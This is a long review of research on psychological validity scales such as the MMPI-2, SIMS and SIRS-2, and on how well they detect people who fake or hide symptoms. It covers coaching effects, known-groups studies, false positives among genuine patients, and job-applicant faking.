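A T score of 86 on F is typical of people with PTSD, though it is more than three standard deviations above the general population's average. To avoid accusing these patients of faking, a psychologist has to set the cutoff on F very high. Proposed cutoffs for F range from 8 to 30 raw points, and Rogers and colleagues recommend the top of that range for PTSD and schizophrenia. A faker who has toned down her answers because of a warning can easily stay below such a high cutoff. The proposed cutoffs for Fp range only from 4 to 9, so a psychologist who doesn't know which disorder is in question is less likely to choose a badly wrong cutoff.

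Rogers and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the high averages in the PTSD row, which is that some of the supposedly genuine patients were feigning without anyone noticing. The researchers had not systematically screened these samples for feigning, so the averages might reflect the illness, a minority of liars, or both.

### Hiding an illness after a warning

The experiments described so far are about people who pretend to be ill, but warning people about validity scales seems to make faking at least as hard to detect when they pretend to be well. Berry, Baer and Wetter (1995), in *Effects of Information About Validity Scales on Underreporting of Symptoms*, offered students incentives to hide psychological problems on the MMPI-2. One group got no information about the validity scales, another got general information and a third got detailed information. A control group answered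 under the standard instructions.

The under-reporting scales separated the uninformed fakers from the control group well, but were much less effective with both informed groups. As in the SIMS experiment, general information was enough to help fakers considerably.

Coaching had a smaller effect in a similar experiment with adults in psychotherapy, who had real symptoms to hide. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to receive brief information about scales that detect an unrealistically positive impression. The scales distinguished uncoached under-reporters reasonably well from people answering normally, and were somewhat less accurate with the coached ones. The effect could have been smaller because the information was brief and because patients may find it harder than healthy students to imagine how someone without their symptoms would answer.

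Improbable-virtue scales such as L are vulnerable to a warning because they depend on fakers not realising that too much virtue looks suspicious. A faker who realises this needs no further knowledge to correct the mistake, and she can do so by admitting a few common faults without revealing any symptom.

A claimant pretending to be ill weakens her claim if she reports fewer symptoms to avoid suspicion, as the briefed students did on the depression questionnaire. Under-reporting scales have no equivalent of Fp, because most people know roughly how healthy people answer.

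Berry and colleagues found one scale, Wsd, that showed promising resistance to coaching. It is an older social desirability scale made from MMPI items, and Rogers and colleagues also mention it as apparently more effective than L and K at detecting defensiveness. It is unclear why Wsd resisted coaching. If the coached students avoided only the kinds of items that the coaching described, Wsd could have looked resistant because its items were different, and coaching that also described those items would remove the resistance.

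*Detecting Coached Underreporting on the MMPI-2 and MMPI-2-RF* (Bolinger, 2009) reached a more favourable conclusion about L and K. Students took the MMPI-2 normally and, a week later, took it again after being told to under-report and coached on how to do it. Their scores on L and K, and on the MMPI-2-RF versions of these scales, still differed between the two sessions. L and K together also worked better than either alone.

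This does not contradict the 1995 result, because Bolinger compared coached students with their own earlier answers, and such comparisons can detect small changes. If every student's L score rose from 3 to 5 out of 15, the difference between sessions would be unmistakable, but a psychologist using a cutoff of 8 would flag no one. A psychologist also sees only one set of answers, and cannot compare a parent's L score with what it would have been if the parent had answered honestly.

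### A memory test

Psychologists who distrust questionnaires can instead use performance tests, which measure what people do rather than what they report. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* used one called the short-term memory test of the Bremer Symptom-Validierung. A computer shows a simple line drawing and then two complicated ones, and the person picks the complicated drawing that contains the simple one. There are 100 trials, so someone who guesses will get about 50 right.

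The task looks hard but is easy. Patients with brain injuries, most of them severe, averaged 97.8 correct answers. The test therefore catches fakers who expect a brain-injured person to do badly on it. The fakers, mostly students, read their instructions a week in advance. The researchers asked some only to simulate a brain injury, gave others a description of its usual symptoms, and gave the rest both the description and advice on avoiding detection.

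Fakers with no coaching averaged 88.1 correct answers, those given the description 85.1, and those also given advice about detection 93.7. A cutoff of fewer than 95 correct answers cleared 90% of the patients and caught 63% of the fakers who had received no advice about detection, but only 42% of those who had. The test therefore lost a third of its sensitivity, comparable to the loss calculated for F, which went from flagging 76% of fakers to 46%. Performance tests and rare-answer scales share this weakness because both rely on fakers having a wrong idea of what real patients do.

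Response times might have offered a way around this, since a faker needs time to decide whether to give the wrong answer. The coached fakers took 1.3 seconds on average to answer correctly, compared with 0.9 seconds for the patients. But the published accuracy figures for response time can't be right. According to them, a cutoff of 0.627 seconds classifies no patient as a faker, yet the average patient took longer than that.

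Studies of tests of this kind disagree about whether detection coaching does more damage than symptom coaching. Boskovic and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis of neurocognitive testing in which symptom coaching did significantly more harm. In the memory experiment, however, fakers who had only read about symptoms did slightly worse than naive fakers and were just as easy to catch. Symptom descriptions may help fakers on some ability tests by telling them which abilities a brain injury spares. For self-report inventories, the evidence that detection coaching matters more is fairly consistent, although the MMPI-3 experiment is an exception.

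### What a warning does to sincere respondents

If coaching helps fakers avoid high scores, a larger share of the remaining high scorers will be sincere. In the earlier example of 1,000 respondents, the scale flagged 80 of the 100 fakers, 160 of the 200 sincere self-flatterers and 70 of the 700 accurate people. Suppose the fakers have all heard about validity scales and the scale flags only 50 of them. The self-flatterers believe their answers, so they have no reason to change them. A psychologist who takes a flag to mean "this person is faking" will now be right 18% of the time instead of 26%. One who takes it to mean "this account is unreliable" will be right 75% of the time, down from 77%.

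This suggests using the warning itself as a test. If a psychologist told everyone about the validity scales and then asked them to answer again, the liars' scores should fall and the sincere self-flatterers' should not. The design resembles Paulhus's comparison of anonymous and public answers, with a warning in place of an audience, and it has the same problem that a change in score doesn't reliably separate the two groups. A headteacher who sincerely denies ever speeding might hear that the questionnaire checks for unlikely claims, think harder and remember speeding on the drive to the train. His score would fall although he had never lied. A liar might keep his answers because he thought changing them would look worse.

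None of the experiments above can show how common such people are, because only the fakers heard about the validity scales, while the honest students and patients answered under ordinary instructions. Outside the laboratory, a lawyer who warns clients about these tests will warn the honest ones too.

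## Studies of job applicants, patients and claimants

Volunteers in an experiment lie because a researcher asked them to, whereas job applicants, patients and claimants may lie to get a job, a pension or a shorter sentence. Studies of such people are more realistic than experiments, but the researcher doesn't know who is honest.

One way to test a validity scale without knowing who lied is to check whether it makes the rest of the test more useful. If the scale detects distorted answers, a psychologist who takes its score into account should predict more accurately how well an applicant will work or how ill a patient is.

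### Suppressors and moderators

McGrath, Mitchell and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for response bias as a source of error variance*, reviewed the studies that had made this check. They argued that anyone who uses a validity scale assumes that biased answers make the test's other scores less accurate and that the scale can detect the bias. If both assumptions hold, the scale should work as a suppressor or moderator.

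A suppressor improves a prediction by removing distortion from another score. To look for one, a researcher fits this equation and checks whether it predicts better than the trait score alone:

predicted outcome = a + b₁ × trait score + b₂ × bias score

Suppose two applicants each score 60 on conscientiousness, but one also claims many improbable virtues. If such claims are a sign of exaggeration, their weight in the equation, b₂, will be negative, and the equation will predict that she is the worse worker. The MMPI's K correction uses the same reasoning but adds points for symptoms patients are thought to be hiding.

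A moderator changes how much another score can tell us. The equation has an extra term:

predicted outcome = a + b₁ × trait score + b₂ × bias score + b₃ × (trait score × bias score)

Suppose each extra point on a depression scale goes with two more days off work among claimants with normal validity scores, but only half a day more among claimants with high ones. Then b₃ is negative. The psychologist should trust a flagged claimant's depression score less, but she has no reason to subtract anything from it. Psychologists use the MMPI in much this way, since they stop interpreting the clinical scales when the validity scores are extreme.

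About 4,000 studies looked relevant, but only 41 had tested a bias scale in either of these ways. McGrath and colleagues found enough studies of personality assessment and of the workplace to conclude that support for bias scales there was weak. For emotional disorders, disability claims and forensic settings, they found too few to conclude anything. A forensic psychologist's blog post, *Response bias* (2010), adds that none of the studies came from real child custody or criminal court proceedings. The only study of a forensic population was about defensive answering and misconduct among prisoners. The best evidence of a real effect was for random or careless answering, but it also came from only a few studies.

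McGrath and colleagues suggested several reasons why the scales might have failed, including that the scales measure bias badly, that bias is too rare or too common in the groups studied to make a difference, and that the outcomes were poor standards of comparison. They did not conclude that people rarely distort their answers. They put the burden of proof on psychologists who use the scales, because false positives deprive people of jobs and benefits.

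McGrath and colleagues deliberately left roughly 99% of the research out of their review, and an anonymous reader of the blog post complained about this. The excluded studies compared people told to fake with honest volunteers. Higher scores among the fakers do not show that a scale improves predictions about real applicants or patients.

### The replies

*Introduction to Assessment Special Section on Validity Scales in Personality Testing* (Erard, 2012) describes the dispute that followed. Rohling and colleagues replied that the review had missed at least five studies in which bias scales moderated predictions. They also objected that it treated evidence about faking good as if it applied to faking bad. McGrath, Kim and Hough answered in an article titled "Our main conclusion stands".

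According to Erard, Leslie Morey, who wrote the PAI, argued that the review's selection rules and narrow definition of statistical evidence made it extremely unlikely to find that any bias scale worked. In *Response bias in assessment of psychopathology*, Morey also maintains that the existing field studies contain evidence of moderation, despite the limitations of the method. Several of the critics had an interest in the outcome. Morey was defending his own test, and Rohling's co-authors included Yossef Ben-Porath, who co-wrote the MMPI-2-RF.

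A simple calculation supports Morey's point that the method is weak. Suppose that real conscientiousness correlates at 0.30 with job performance, and that a fifth of the variation in applicants' scores comes from exaggeration unrelated to performance. The scores will then correlate with performance at 0.268. Correcting for exaggeration with a perfect measure would bring the correlation back to 0.30, and a study would need about 400 applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the bias scale correlates at 0.5 with exaggeration, the correction raises the correlation only to 0.275, and the study would need about 1,900 applicants. Moderation is usually even harder to detect, because few people in an ordinary sample have extreme scores on both scales.

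An improvement from 0.268 to 0.275 is small enough to explain why small studies find nothing. It also gives employers little reason to use the scales, because it would make almost no difference to how well their recruits perform.

Later studies with larger samples did find moderation. Erard describes one by Wiggins and colleagues, who divided 2,275 people in disability litigation by their scores on the MMPI-2-RF's validity scales. About a quarter scored above the manual's cutoffs for over-reporting. Their clinical scale scores correlated significantly less with other measures of the same problems, such as the Beck Depression Inventory, than the other claimants' scores did.

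This is the kind of evidence McGrath and colleagues had asked for, but the other measures were also questionnaires that the claimants filled in themselves. The result shows that the over-reporters' answers did not fit together as well as other people's. Lying would explain this, but so would confusion or poor understanding of their own symptoms.

The largest test examined under-reporting on the Childhood Trauma Questionnaire, which has three extra items to detect people who minimise or deny maltreatment. *Assessing childhood maltreatment on the population level in Germany* describes this test, a re-analysis of 24 samples with 19,652 people in all. Minimising had a small but significant effect, making the questionnaire worse at distinguishing between groups. In the re-analysis itself, *Minimization of Childhood Maltreatment Is Common and Consequential*, the researchers suggest that some earlier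 studies missed the effect because their samples were unsuitable for detecting it. They also found that minimising is a matter of degree, so no simple cut score separates valid questionnaires from invalid ones.

Morey was therefore right that bias scales can moderate other scores and that small field studies will often miss this. But the later findings are about claimants and memories of childhood. They do not show that the scales used in hiring work, and McGrath and colleagues had more evidence on hiring.

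### Job applicants

Filipkowski (2012), in *Impression Management across Applicant and Incumbent Contexts*, explains that employers may use impression management scores to correct applicants' personality scores or to eliminate applicants. But Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996), in *Role of social desirability in personality testing for personnel selection*, found that removing the effects of social desirability from scores on the Big Five, the five broad traits that most personality psychologists use, did not change how well the scores predicted job performance. Hough and colleagues had reported a similar result in 1990. They compared how well personality scores predicted outcomes for people who answered accurately and for people whose answers were overly desirable, and fewer than a third of the comparisons showed a significant difference.

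Correcting scores with these scales could fail to help because faking is harmless or because the scales do not measure faking. Griffith and Peterson (2008) favour the second explanation in *The Failure of Social Desirability Measures to Capture Applicant Faking Behavior*. An applicant who exaggerates her diligence but admits to speeding escapes the correction, while one who really is as good as he claims loses points.

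Faking can strongly affect who gets hired even if it barely affects how well a test predicts performance. *Do applicants fake?* found that faking changed the rank order of applicants, but the study did not measure performance, so it could not show whether the test predicted performance any worse.

An invented example shows how large this difference can be. Suppose that 30% of applicants fake, the lower end of the range found in that study, and that each raises her conscientiousness score by one standard deviation. Suppose also that fakers are no more or less conscientious than anyone else, and that the employer hires the top 10%. The correlation between test scores and performance falls only from 0.30 to 0.27, and the average performance advantage of the people hired falls by about a tenth. An employer who looks only at performance would hardly notice. But fakers get about 70% of the jobs,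 and honest applicants lose more than half the places they would otherwise have won.

A good validity scale would help honest applicants, but the scales employers have may harm some of them. *Response bias* reports that people from minority groups tend to score higher on positive impression management, so screening on those scores has disproportionately eliminated qualified minority candidates.

Testing the same applicants again when they have less to gain is a better way to find out what their scores mean. In *Substance and style in socially desirable responding* (2007), Finnish researchers tested army officer trainees on two of Paulhus's scales when they applied and again three years later. The scales were self-deceptive enhancement (SDE) and communion management, which measures supposedly deliberate claims to be dutiful and good. They ran the study twice, with 57 trainees and then with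 62.

The trainees generally scored higher as applicants than they did three years later, as one would expect if some of them were exaggerating to get in. But their rank order was fairly stable, so those who made the most flattering claims as applicants tended to do so again later. An applicant's high score therefore seems to combine a temporary response to the selection process with something more lasting, which could be a real virtue, a flattering self-image or a habit of exaggerating. The researchers concluded that both scales measure all of these in varying amounts.

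This finding is a problem for employers who use the scales to catch liars. An employer who rejects everyone above a cutoff will reject some people who raised their scores to get the job, but also people who would have described themselves the same way with no job at stake.

The samples were small, and they could include only applicants whom the army accepted and who were still there three years later. Those who exaggerated most recklessly may have been rejected. Some scores may also have fallen because three years of training made the trainees see themselves more modestly, rather than because they had faked their earlier answers.

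### Prisoners and claimants sorted by other evidence

In clinics and courts, researchers often use known-groups studies, which compare people who appear from other evidence to be feigning with people who appear genuine.

*Detecting malingering mental illness in forensics* (De Marchi and Balboni, 2018) reports a simulation study and a known-groups study, both with male inmates of prisons in northern Italy. In the simulation, 35 inmates with no history of mental illness pretended to be psychiatric patients, and 36 similar inmates answered honestly. In the known-groups study, all the inmates had a psychiatric diagnosis. The 35 "genuine patients" had been diagnosed before prison and reported many symptoms on a checklist, while the 22 "suspected malingerers" had been diagnosed only in prison and reported few.

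| Scale | d, simulators against honest inmates | d, suspected malingerers against genuine patients |
|---|---|---|
| SIMS | 3.80 | 0.43 |
| Negative Impression (PAI) | 2.83 | 0.04 |
| Fc, answers rare among offenders (MMPI-2) | 1.74 | 0.06 |
| Fp, answers rare among psychiatric patients (MMPI-2) | 1.24 | 0.02 |

The scales separated the simulators from the honest inmates very well but were almost useless at separating the suspected malingerers from the patients. In the known-groups study, only the SIMS, a 75-item malingering questionnaire, showed a significant difference. At a cutoff of 14, it flagged 17 of the suspected malingerers (77%) and 18 of the genuine patients (51%), so a flag was slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

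The problem may be how the groups were chosen rather than the scales. The suspected malingerers had reported few symptoms on the checklist, which is odd for people pretending to be ill. Prison may have made some of them anxious for the first time. They also had nothing to gain from the study, and the researchers had told them to answer honestly. De Marchi and Balboni argue that malingering becomes a habit, but they admit that their criteria were "somewhat arbitrary". If many of the 22 were not malingering, the scales should not have separated the groups.

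Even so, the 51% is a reason to be cautious about the SIMS. The patients it flagged had been diagnosed before they had any prison sentence to reduce, though De Marchi and Balboni accept that some may have exaggerated.

Mazza, Orrù and colleagues (2019), in *Indicators to distinguish symptom accentuators from symptom producers*, sorted people more carefully. They studied Italians who were suing for psychological injury and had all been diagnosed with chronic adjustment disorder, a lasting reaction to a stressful event. A psychiatrist and a psychologist interviewed each claimant separately. Without seeing any test scores, they judged whether the diagnosis fitted the claimant's medical documents and the emotions he showed in the interview, and whether his symptoms fitted the difficulties he reported in daily life. They disagreed 34 times and dropped 12 claimants they could not agree on.

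Claimants who passed all three checks were classed as "consistent". Those who passed the document check but failed one of the others were "accentuators", thought to be exaggerating real symptoms. Those who failed at least two were "producers", thought to be inventing symptoms. The table gives average scores on the SIMS and on two MMPI-2-RF validity scales, F-r (rare answers) and FBS-r (the revised Fake Bad Scale).

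| Group | SIMS | F-r (T score) | FBS-r (T score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent (49) | 10.4 | 63 | 56 |
| Accentuators (44) | 16.5 | 71 | 65 |
| Producers (39) | 23.2 | 84 | 73 |

The SIMS distinguished all three groups. The producers and the consistent claimants differed by a d of about 2.4, far more than the known groups in the Italian prisons did, probably because the consistent claimants had only mild disorders, whereas the prison patients had been selected partly for reporting many symptoms.

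The experts' judgements were independent of the tests, which is a strength. But the experts judged whether a claimant's story was coherent, and an honest person can tell an incoherent story. A claimant who can't identify his own feelings may show little emotion in the interview and describe his difficulties at work badly. He would then fail two of the checks and count as a producer. The producers were also nine years younger on average than the consistent claimants, and the groups differed in education, which may affect how people present themselves to a psychiatrist.

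### The SIRS-2 interview

The most respected test for feigned mental illness is the Structured Interview of Reported Symptoms (SIRS). A psychologist asks about symptoms that are rare, absurd or unlikely to occur together, compares the person's reports with his behavior, and classifies him as genuine, indeterminate, or probably or definitely feigning.

Researchers often call the SIRS the gold standard. Green and Rosenfeld (2011), in *Evaluating the Gold Standard*, reviewed 26 studies of it and found that studies done after its publication had higher sensitivity but lower specificity than its manual reported. The SIRS also worked better with simulators than with people suspected of feigning, and it misclassified genuine patients as feigning more often than it did non-patients.

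Its developers published a second edition, the SIRS-2, in 2010. They had found many false positives among trauma patients, mainly people with dissociative disorders, who can lose their sense of a continuous identity. So they added new scales and new rules for classifying people, but kept the questions. The publisher, PAR, gives a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.975 on its page for the *Structured Interview of Reported Symptoms, 2nd Edition*. Mazza and colleagues cite a comparison of the two editions among forensic patients that found much lower sensitivities. The last two columns of the table below use the predictive-value formula and the publisher's base rate of 31.8% feigning.

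| Figures | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flag is right | No flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRS-2, publisher | 0.80 | 0.975 | 94% | 91% |
| SIRS-2, later comparison | 0.368 | 0.943 | 75% | 76% |
| Original SIRS, same comparison | 0.474 | 0.920 | 73% | 79% |

In the later comparison, the new edition catches about a fifth fewer feigners than the old one, and its flags are hardly more trustworthy.

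The indeterminate category may be one reason for the gap between the publisher's figures and the later ones. Suppose that 100 people feign and the interview classifies 37 as feigning, 9 as genuine and 54 as indeterminate. Its sensitivity is 37% if we count all 100 people, but 80% if we leave out the indeterminate cases. Palo Alto University's *SIRS-2 Not as Useful as SIRS for Identifying Feigned Psychopathology* reports that critics have accused the developers of calculating accuracy in a non-standard way.

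Anthony Tarescavage and David Glassmire compared the SIRS and SIRS-2 using the records of 263 criminal defendants in a high-security psychiatric hospital. They presumed that 39 of these patients were feigning, based on scores above conservative cutoffs on other tests for it. The original SIRS classified 34 of the 39 as feigning, and the SIRS-2 classified 21. In most cases where the editions disagreed, the SIRS classified the person as feigning and the SIRS-2 gave an indeterminate result. Tarescavage and Glassmire advise psychologists to keep considering feigning when the SIRS-2 result is indeterminate.

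All of the patients had been charged with a crime, and their treatment teams had referred them for psychological evaluation. The researchers could not properly measure how much specificity the SIRS-2 had gained, because that requires a group of defendants who are clearly genuine, and they thought their records were inadequate for identifying one.

### How most flagged patients can be genuine

The SIMS has the opposite weakness to the SIRS-2 and flags too many honest people. In 2014 Richard Rogers, Emily Robinson and Nathan Gillard tested it with psychiatric inpatients, most of whom had post-traumatic stress disorder. At the manual's cutoff of more than 14, it flagged 72% of the patients who were answering honestly (a specificity of 0.28).

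Suppose that 250 of 1,000 such inpatients are feigning. The SIMS will flag 540 of the 750 genuine patients. Even if it also flags all 250 feigners, 68% of the people it flags will be genuine. If only 100 of the 1,000 are feigning, at least 87% of the people it flags will be genuine. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than 42% of the patients are feigning.

The developers validated the SIMS on healthy students, who have few symptoms to report when they answer honestly. A patient with nightmares, poor concentration and a failing memory has real symptoms that resemble some of the items, and so may score high without faking.

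Raising the cutoff enough to protect these patients would make the test miss most fakers. Rogers, Robinson and Gillard calculated that very high specificity would require a cutoff above 44. The Italian inmates who simulated mental illness averaged 37.5 on the SIMS, and all of them exceeded the usual cutoff. If their scores followed a bell curve, fewer than a quarter would exceed 44.

Rogers and his co-authors therefore tried scoring the same items differently. They made one scale from the 15 items that fewer than 10% of the honest patients but more than 25% of the feigners endorsed. They made another from 13 pairs of symptoms that feigners, but not honest patients, tended to report together. Like the MMPI's Fp scale, both use honest patients as the baseline, so they depend on which patients were sampled. Most of these patients had PTSD, so the new scales could misjudge people with schizophrenia.

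There is some evidence that scales built this way can work for severely ill people. *Evaluating Item Endorsement Rates for the MMPI-2-RF F-r and Fp-r* examined the answers of 438 inpatients whom courts had found not guilty by reason of insanity and who had no known reason to exaggerate. For 20 of the 21 items on the revised Fp scale, no more than 20% of them gave the scored answer. But patients who hope to be released may have a reason to hide strange experiences, which would make the scored answers look rarer than they are.

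The Self-Report Symptom Inventory, a newer questionnaire that mixes items about genuine symptoms with items about false ones, also does much better than the SIMS on this point. In *The Self-Report Symptom Inventory (SRSI)*, researchers gave it to 40 carefully selected forensic inpatients and told them to answer honestly. Only two exceeded the more lenient cutoff for false symptoms. With so few patients, the true rate of false positives could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

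### The Fake Bad Scale

The most public dispute over false positives has been about the MMPI's Fake Bad Scale. The psychologist Paul Lees-Haley made the scale in 1991 to detect malingering in people suing over injuries. He chose its 43 items partly by comparing the answers of people he considered malingerers with those of people he considered genuinely injured, and partly from his own observations of malingerers. The publishers added it to the official scoring in 2006. In 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some psychologists objected that it would brand people with real injuries as fakers.

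Its defenders have a lot of data. In 2006 Nathaniel Nelson and two colleagues pooled studies of 1,615 people judged to be over-reporting and 2,049 comparison patients, and found a difference of d = 0.94 between the groups. An update in 2010 covered 5,341 people and again supported using the scale in forensic work. By 2015 American neuropsychologists used it more than any other MMPI validity scale.

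A d of 0.94 shows that the groups differ, but it does not answer the objection. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that clears 90% of genuine patients would catch only about 37% of over-reporters. A lower cutoff would catch more over-reporters but also flag more genuine patients. Whether a psychologist should lower it depends on what happens to the people she flags, so she needs more than data about the scale to decide.

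The data from Rome suggest that the scale's detection rate depends heavily on how researchers choose the fakers. Mazza and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the revised scale, FBS-r, caught 84% of people feigning mental disorders at a cutoff of 80. But the producers in their own study averaged only 73. If those scores followed a bell curve, a cutoff of 80 would flag about 30% of the producers, 19% of the accentuators and 3 or 4% of the consistent claimants. The cutoff would therefore rarely flag people whose accounts are consistent, but it would miss most of those whom the experts thought were inventing their symptoms.

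FBS-r scores also did not differ significantly between the producers and the accentuators. This matters in court because an accentuator has a real injury and may deserve some compensation. The name "Fake Bad Scale" suggests to a jury that anyone with a high score is faking, whereas its other name, "Symptom Validity Scale", suggests only that the reported symptoms may be unreliable.

### Using one test to judge another

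Defenders of validity scales often cite studies of claimants in which the scales agree with other tests. *The Comparative Capacity of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory–2* covered 742 disability claimants and used a short interview, the Miller Forensic Assessment of Symptoms Test, to identify suspected malingerers. *Examination of the MMPI-3 over-reporting scales in a forensic disability sample* (2020) also compared the scales with other validity tests, in 550 people, nearly all of them seeking workers' compensation.

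Agreement of this kind helps show whether someone's account is unreliable, but it is poor evidence of lying, because two tests may make the same mistake. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claimants are feigning, that another 100 sincerely overestimate how ill they are, and that two tests both flag exactly these 200 people. If a researcher uses one test to define the malingerers, the other will have a sensitivity and a specificity of 100%, even though half of the people it flags are sincere.

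The SIRS has this problem too. De Marchi and Balboni point out that it correlates with the SIMS and the PAI's Negative Impression scale, which researchers have used it to validate. They therefore used clinical histories instead, which led to the odd groups described above.

A standard whose mistakes are independent of the test's makes a good test look bad. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 claimants are feigning, and that the experts who sort them recognise 80% of the feigners and 90% of the honest people. They will call 160 feigners and 80 honest people malingerers. Of these 240 people, a perfect test would flag only the 160 feigners, so its sensitivity would appear to be 67%. A low sensitivity in a known-groups study can therefore result from a poor test or from the experts' mistakes.

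Researchers sometimes look instead for answers that change over time, on the theory that liars forget what they said. Rogers, Vitacco and Kurus repeated the SIRS with 52 forensic inpatients who were probably not feigning. They warn that patients' accounts of their illnesses often change a lot, and that confusion, poor insight, imprecise tests or real changes in symptoms explain this better than clumsy malingering does.

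The source of a referral can also affect who looks like a malingerer. Svete, Tindell and colleagues studied 1,300 people examined by a forensic psychiatry practice in Kentucky. Among those who failed at least three validity scales, the odds of malingering were about twice as high for people without a college education, and also for people referred by the opposing side's lawyers. Those lawyers may be good at spotting doubtful claims, or examiners may be readier to doubt the people they refer. Less educated people may lie more often, or they may misread more of the questions. Choosing between these explanations would require independent evidence of which claimants were lying.

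## Checks against other people's reports, behaviour and invented facts

Researchers who study claimants and prisoners seldom have trustworthy evidence of who is lying. They can get better evidence about ordinary volunteers by asking a volunteer's wife or flatmate what he is like, or by giving him some money and watching what he does with it.

These checks bear on a long dispute over whether people score high on desirability scales because they describe themselves too favourably ("style") or because they really are honest, agreeable and self-controlled ("substance"). McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, compared 215 adults' reports about themselves with ratings by their spouses, and concluded that the scales contained "more substance than style".

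The choice of reading can decide what happens to a job applicant. Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2022), in *Why it is impossible to give the right response*, imagine an applicant responding to "I never cover up my mistakes". If she agrees, a recruiter who favours the style reading takes her for a liar, and if she disagrees, she admits to covering up mistakes.

How a lie scale is interpreted can also reverse a scientific finding. Feldman and three colleagues asked 276 people online how much they swore and gave them Eysenck's lie scale. Those who swore more had lower lie scores, so the team concluded that people who swear tend to be honest. De Vries, Hilbig and colleagues, in *Honest People Tend to Use Less—Not More—Profanity*, replied that the team had read the scale backwards. One item is "Do you always practice what you preach?", and a "yes" raises the lie score. If the people who answer "yes"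 are generally more honest than the others, the same data suggest that honest people swear less.

### What friends and spouses report

De Vries, Zettler and Hilbig (2014), in *Rethinking Trait Conceptions of Social Desirability Scales*, asked 1,106 students to fill in the BIDR about themselves, and asked a friend, relative or partner of each to fill it in about the student. The students' ratings and the other person's ratings correlated at 0.45 for impression management (IM), the supposed lie scale, and at 0.34 for self-deceptive enhancement (SDE). Students who claimed good conduct therefore tended to be rated as well behaved by someone who knew them.

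The students and their friends also completed a questionnaire on honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness and modesty. In the students' own answers, honesty-humility correlated at 0.56 with IM. That result alone proves little, since a student who lies about eavesdropping may also lie about being sincere. But when the researchers compared one person's rating of IM with the other person's rating of honesty-humility, the correlation was still 0.32. A student's lies on the questionnaire could not produce that correlation unless the friend believed the same false things about the student.

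In their later comment on swearing, de Vries and colleagues go further and argue that if high scorers were lying, their answers and their friends' should correlate negatively. This is too strong. Suppose that 50 of 100 drivers speed and that their friends know who does. The 50 careful drivers truthfully deny speeding, and half of the speeders deny it too. A third of the denials are then lies, yet the drivers' answers correlate with their friends' at 0.58. The correlation would fall to zero only if every speeder lied, and it would turn negative only if some careful drivers also confessed to speeding. A correlation of 0.45 therefore shows that IM scores contain a good deal of truth, but many high scorers could still be lying.

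Students rated the item "I never swear" from 1 to 7 for themselves, and their friends rated it about them. Of the students, 12% chose 6 or 7, compared with 21% of the friends. On this item, the students as a group described themselves less favourably than their friends did. De Vries and colleagues infer from the spread of answers that many people ignore the word "never" and take the item to ask roughly how often they swear. Interpreting the item as a measure of response style depends on that word, because "never" makes the claim improbable.

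Uziel (2014), in *Impression management ("Lie") scales are associated with interpersonally oriented self-control, not other-deception*, reports four smaller studies that found a similar result for IM but a different one for SDE.

- In the first, 99 people described themselves as they were and as they would ideally like to be, in a setting that was not anonymous. People high on SDE described themselves as close to their ideal. People high on IM were relatively humble, which is not what one would expect of people trying to impress.
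- In the second, 70 people and someone who knew each of them filled in the scales. Agreement was strong only for IM.
- In the third, 182 people described themselves, and self-control was central to the self-image of those high on either scale.
- In the fourth, informants for 95 people confirmed the self-control of those high on IM, but not of those high on SDE.

This fits half of Paulhus's theory, since people with an inflated self-image should have friends who do not share it. It contradicts the other half, since friends back up the people who, according to the theory, are misleading others. The agreement of 0.34 on SDE in the larger study suggests that the inflated self-images are also partly accurate, though friends may mistake confidence for good judgement.

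Uziel thinks that IM measures self-control that people exert mainly in company. In *Impression management in daily life*, Uziel and Schmidt-Barad tested this by texting 154 students three times a day for ten days to ask whether they were alone and how self-controlled they felt. Students with high IM scores reported more self-control with other people than alone, while SDE scores showed no such pattern. These were self-reports, which are weaker evidence than reports from friends. The result also makes it harder to separate a real trait from faking. Someone who behaves better when others are watching has a real trait, but the same trait might lead him to give more favourable answers when an employer is reading them.

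Stability over time is even weaker evidence. Perinelli (2026), in *Substantive individual differences in social desirability*, followed 2,648 Dutch people through six annual surveys. Their rank order on a ten-item desirability scale was highly stable, as it is for personality traits, and scores were related to the Big Five. But someone who habitually lies, or who sincerely overrates themselves, would also give similar answers from year to year.

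### Why a scale can detect exaggeration and still be useless

Connelly and Chang (2016), in *A Meta‐Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style*, tried to measure how much a desirability score reflects personality traits and how much it reflects distortion in self-report. They pooled studies of people's personality ratings of themselves, other people's ratings of them, desirability scores and performance. They treated what the self-ratings share with other people's ratings as the trait, and what appears only in the self-ratings as distortion.

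They found that the distortion is real and harmful. People whose self-ratings were inflated in this sense tended to perform worse, and the inflation hides part of the relationship between personality and performance. Desirability scales pick up some of this inflation, but conscientiousness, emotional stability and agreeableness influence the scales more strongly.

That explains why correcting scores for desirability does so little for employers. In the earlier example, applicants' conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.268 with job performance, because a fifth of the variation in them came from exaggeration. Suppose an employer has a desirability scale that correlates at 0.3 with exaggeration and at 0.4 with real conscientiousness. If she subtracts the part of each applicant's score that the scale predicts, the correlation with performance falls to 0.24, because the correction removes more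 real conscientiousness than exaggeration. If the scale were unrelated to real conscientiousness, the correction would raise the correlation, but only to 0.271.

All of this relies on informants, and Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott think they are trusted too much. In *Are social desirability scales desirable?* (2021) they point out that informants usually like the person they are rating and want to present him well, so the self-report and the informant's report may both be too rosy. Acquaintances may also be poor judges of some traits, such as honesty.

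The first objection holds only if the people who overrate themselves most also have the friends who overrate them most. If every friend exaggerated by the same amount, the average rating would rise but the correlation would not. The condition could well be met in a close marriage, or where a friend knows about someone's private conduct mainly from that person's own stories. A woman who has said for years that she never gossips, for example, may have convinced her friends. The second objection has the opposite effect, because friends who judge honesty badly would make agreement look too low. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

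### What high scorers do with money

Researchers can measure behaviour instead of asking informants. In the cheating experiment described earlier, 139 people each tossed a coin twice in private and received five euros if they reported exactly two successes. If everyone were honest, about 25% would report this. If 40% of a group reported it, about a fifth of the people who had lost must have lied. The researchers could therefore estimate how many people cheated without knowing which ones, and so show that low IM scorers cheated more.

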